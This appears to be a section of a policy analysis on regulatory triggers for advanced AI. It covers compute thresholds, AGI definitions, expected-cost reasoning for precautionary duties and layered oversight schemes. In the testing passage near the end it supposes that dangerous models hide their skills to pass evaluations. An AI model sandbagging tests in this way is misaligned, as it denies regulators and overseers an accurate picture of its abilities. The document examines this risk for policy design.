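These verdicts are judgements based on published evidence and the invented descriptions. The tests agree only about Gato, and they are right about it.

Five of the six tests miss the biological model because they require breadth, language or image output, or long independent work. A lower compute threshold for models trained on biological data would catch it, and would not necessarily burden many developers. Heim and Koessler wrote in July 2024 that researchers had identified only one model that seemed to exceed the threshold of 10^23 operations in President Biden's order.

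Whether the frontier model meets the performance and economic definitions depends on which tasks one counts. The ability average does not trigger safety duties, because a model that stores no lasting memories cannot score above 90%, however well it attacks an operating system.

Whether the distilled model triggers safety duties can depend on which compute is counted. Its own training took 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. But Heim and Koessler quote a recital of the AI Act that also counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Suppose the teacher has 10^12 parameters and wrote 10^12 tokens of answers, at about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. That adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP, for a total of 3 × 10^24, which is still below the threshold. The European Commission could designate the model anyway, but only if officials notice it. Arnold and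 Bernardo suggest that the treatment of such models should depend on the duty. Developers could file one set of paperwork for several similar models, but rules meant to prevent a particular misuse may have to cover distilled copies too.

The robot comes closest to triggering the economic test. In the invented economy of 100 workers, a robot that did all 16 physical care tasks better than people would be doing work that accounts for 48% of the hours but only 26% of the wages. Its autonomy is undecided because a day of housework could count as one long job or fifty short ones. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that leaving physical tasks out of a definition of AGI is a judgement about which work is valuable, not a technical necessity. They cite a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine enters an average American home and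 makes coffee. If the robot passed this test, no verdict in the table would change.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would oversee the robot more closely, because they hold that systems with comprehensive control of a physical environment, such as fully autonomous humanoids, need the strictest oversight. Machinery law would cover the robot's accidents, but probably not deliberate misuse.

### Settling a dispute and taking a precaution

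In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones distinguishes four purposes for a definition of AGI. For coordination, people need only a shared vocabulary, which can stay vague. For forecasting, the definition should follow a measurable trend. For adjudication, or deciding whether a particular system qualifies, independent judges must be able to reach the same verdict. For risk-gating, or starting protective action early, some false alarms are acceptable.

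Aguilera Briones scored several definitions on how well they could be used for adjudication, with criteria such as whether they include a test and specify whom a system is compared with. The ten-ability definition tied for the best result, with three high marks and two partial ones, while the Charter's definition got five partial marks. Yet the ability average is the only test in the table that none of the five systems would trigger. Lowering the pass mark would help only a little. At 50%, GPT-5 would have triggered it in 2025, but the biological model would still score close to zero. The marks are provisional because Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and scored them alone, and acknowledges that nobody has tested whether other evaluators would agree.

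Some invented costs show how far apart adjudication and precaution are. Suppose that missing a dangerous system costs 100, that imposing a duty on a harmless one costs 1, and that a regulator thinks a system is dangerous with probability p. Imposing the duty has an expected cost of 1 × (1 − p), and doing nothing has an expected cost of 100 × p. The duty should begin when

100p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/101 ≈ 1%.

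At exactly that probability, the regulator would impose the duty on 100 harmless systems for every dangerous one, and the total burden would equal the harm prevented. In a contract dispute, one company loses roughly what the other gains, so a wrong ruling costs about the same whichever side it favors. The judge should therefore ask only which answer is more likely, which sets the threshold at 50%.

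If a false alarm causes a loss of F and a miss causes a loss of M, the duty should begin at a probability of F ÷ (F + M). Halting a large training run on a false alarm might cause a loss of 25, which raises the threshold to 25/125 = 20%. A short report might cause a loss of 0.1, which lowers it to about 0.1%. The same probability can therefore justify a report but not a halt. This assumes that the duty prevents all the harm. If it prevents only a tenth, the effective value of M falls from 100 to 10, and the threshold for the original duty rises from 1% to 9%.

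Companies rarely base their thresholds on calculations of expected harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores OpenAI 16% for setting a risk tolerance. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it does not explicitly connect its capability thresholds to that definition. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tries to make this connection by deriving common thresholds for biological and cyber misuse from expected harm, taking into account how a developer releases its model. For automated AI research, it uses the observed speed of AI progress instead. Common thresholds would also help outsiders compare companies, which currently set their thresholds differently.

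Developers have sometimes acted on a low probability. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that in 2025 several of them announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further tests would show a threshold had been crossed. By contrast, Anthropic's draft bill for the US Congress would limit government action against advanced models to cases of imminent, catastrophic risk, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). If a court took that to mean a 90% probability, the formula gives F = 9M, so the law would treat wrongly blocking one model as nine times worse than missing one catastrophe. A bar that high makes some sense for a step as drastic as blocking a model, but it would be far too high for ordering a test.

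### Whether "AGI" should carry any duties

Microsoft and OpenAI removed AGI from their contract in 2026, and some researchers think the field should stop organising itself around the term. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) is about research goals, but much of its argument also applies to legal duties.

They argue that a shared word creates an illusion of agreement, since people who mean different things by AGI can all support building it. Legislators could likewise pass a law about AGI without agreeing on what it covers, and the disagreement would surface only in court. Vague terms also lead to claims that nobody can refute. Definitions that look technical still involve choices about whose work and which abilities matter. Companies with money at stake often make these choices without involving the people affected or experts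 from other fields.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also describe a "generality debt", which builds up when people rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. They list eight meanings of generality in machine learning, including the variety of a system's tasks, its range of data and its ability to handle unfamiliar problems. Legislators who write "general" into a law without choosing among these meanings put off the same decision, and a company would probably have to make it when first contacted by a regulator.

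They would replace AGI with many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people. They take seriously the reply that better definitions could fix the problem, and they credit Morris and colleagues with making disagreements explicit. But they think people value AGI as a goal largely because it promises a single vision for the field, which conflicts with having many goals. They also doubt that careful definitions can remove the hype attached to the word.

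There is a strong case for dropping the word, but disagreement about its meaning is not enough reason to do so. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves give privacy and fairness as examples of contested concepts, and they cite the view that disagreement helps the idea of privacy adapt to new technology. Legislators still attach duties to both. The important difference is that judges can work out what privacy means over decades, usually after someone has complained of harm, while an AI safety trigger may have to work the first time.

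The best argument for keeping some broad concept is that a list covers only the dangers its writers thought of. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) observes that there has been no systematic, standard way to identify high-risk abilities ahead of time, which is why governments use compute instead. Small doubts about unlisted skills also add up. Suppose that a list omits five dangerous skills and that a leading model has a 0.5% chance of having each one, independently of the others. No single skill reaches the 1% bar from the earlier calculation, but the chance of at least one is

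1 − 0.995^5 ≈ 2.5%.

A regulator would then be right to investigate the model even without being able to name the danger. A narrow model gives much less reason for this worry, because people know roughly what it can do.

This supports measuring breadth, but not writing "AGI" into law. As one alternative, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes auditing general-purpose systems that are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. Nobody has to decide whether such a system matches a human, and the standard rises automatically as models improve. But a system can leave the category just by getting older, so known dangers would still need their own thresholds.

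### Triggers in layers

No single measure is early, accurate and cheap, so several proposals use them in sequence. Heim and Koessler would first use compute, which is cheap to measure, to identify models that may need a regulator's attention, and then test those models for dangerous skills to decide which safeguards they need. They argue that a crude measure should trigger only duties that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as notification and testing, while a more accurate measure can justify expensive ones. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise argues that thresholds for compute, capability and risk serve different purposes and cannot replace one another. The California report also concludes that compute works best as a first filter, if lawmakers use it at all.

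A compute filter saves money on testing, but later layers cannot catch the dangerous models it excludes. Suppose that developers release 1,000 models, of which 10 are dangerous, and that the tests identify every dangerous model they examine. Suppose also that missing a dangerous model costs 100 times as much as a false alarm. If the filter passes 50 models on for testing, including 9 of the dangerous ones, it saves 950 tests but misses one dangerous model. The filter is therefore worth having only if a test costs more than 100/950, or about 0.11, times as much as a false alarm. As tests become cheaper, the regulator should lower the filter's compute threshold and test more models.

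The filter can also use more than one criterion. *Frontier AI Auditing* leaves narrow systems out of its definition but suggests that a regulator could add thresholds for particular risks, any one of which would be enough. A filter could combine the EU's 10^25 threshold for general models with a 10^23 threshold for biological models, and also include any model distilled from a covered model. Of the five systems in the table, the biological model, the frontier model and the distilled model would then go on to skill tests. Gato would not, and the robot would only if its developer had built it from a covered general model.

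The tests should be able to end duties as well as start them. Suppose a regulator puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 5%, and that a test clears 95% of harmless models but only 10% of dangerous ones. If the model passes, the probability falls to

(0.05 × 0.10) ÷ (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.6%,

which is below the 1% bar, so the duty can end. But if dangerous models can hide their skills well enough to pass 90% of the time, the probability falls only to 4.7%, and the duty should continue. Arnold and Bernardo suggest another way out: exempting a model that has not materially added to a particular risk after months of use. That would be reasonable for light duties, though a few quiet months are weak evidence about a rare catastrophe.

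A third layer could limit what a model does without approval. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast an AI that recommends financial trades with one that carries out trades worth millions, and an AI that suggests a diagnosis with one that administers the treatment. They warn that applying identical standards to both kinds of agent would create needless barriers for some and dangerous gaps for others. A model that crossed a cyber threshold might be allowed to propose software repairs but need a person's approval before running code on anyone else's computers. Such a limit would have to bind the company that operates the model, because users can remove an approval step from a model they have downloaded.

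*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that existing thresholds govern what developers must do but barely address who may obtain a dangerous ability. It proposes tiers of access based on the same thresholds and tests. OpenAI voluntarily did something similar when it gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's strongest cyber abilities.

Governments have adopted the first two layers in part. Heim and Koessler approve of the EU's use of compute to select models, but want the safeguards to depend on test results, not on compute alone. In California, New York and Illinois, the second layer consists of thresholds that developers write themselves. Proposals for international treaties often begin with a similar filter, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). None of these laws sets a general limit on how far a frontier model may act alone. Aguirre's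 proposal comes closer, because strong autonomy can move a system into a stricter tier.

In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Size, like revenue, can miss a small company with an influential model, and the California report gives the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. It adds that a size rule can cover huge firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. A Senate draft would add a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models, and would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

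A federal law could change states' triggers even if it did not override state law. According to the California Department of Technology's *transparency in frontier ai act* page, the department's yearly review must align the state's definitions with any in federal law, as far as that fits the purposes of California's act. A poorly chosen federal trigger could therefore replace a better one in state law.
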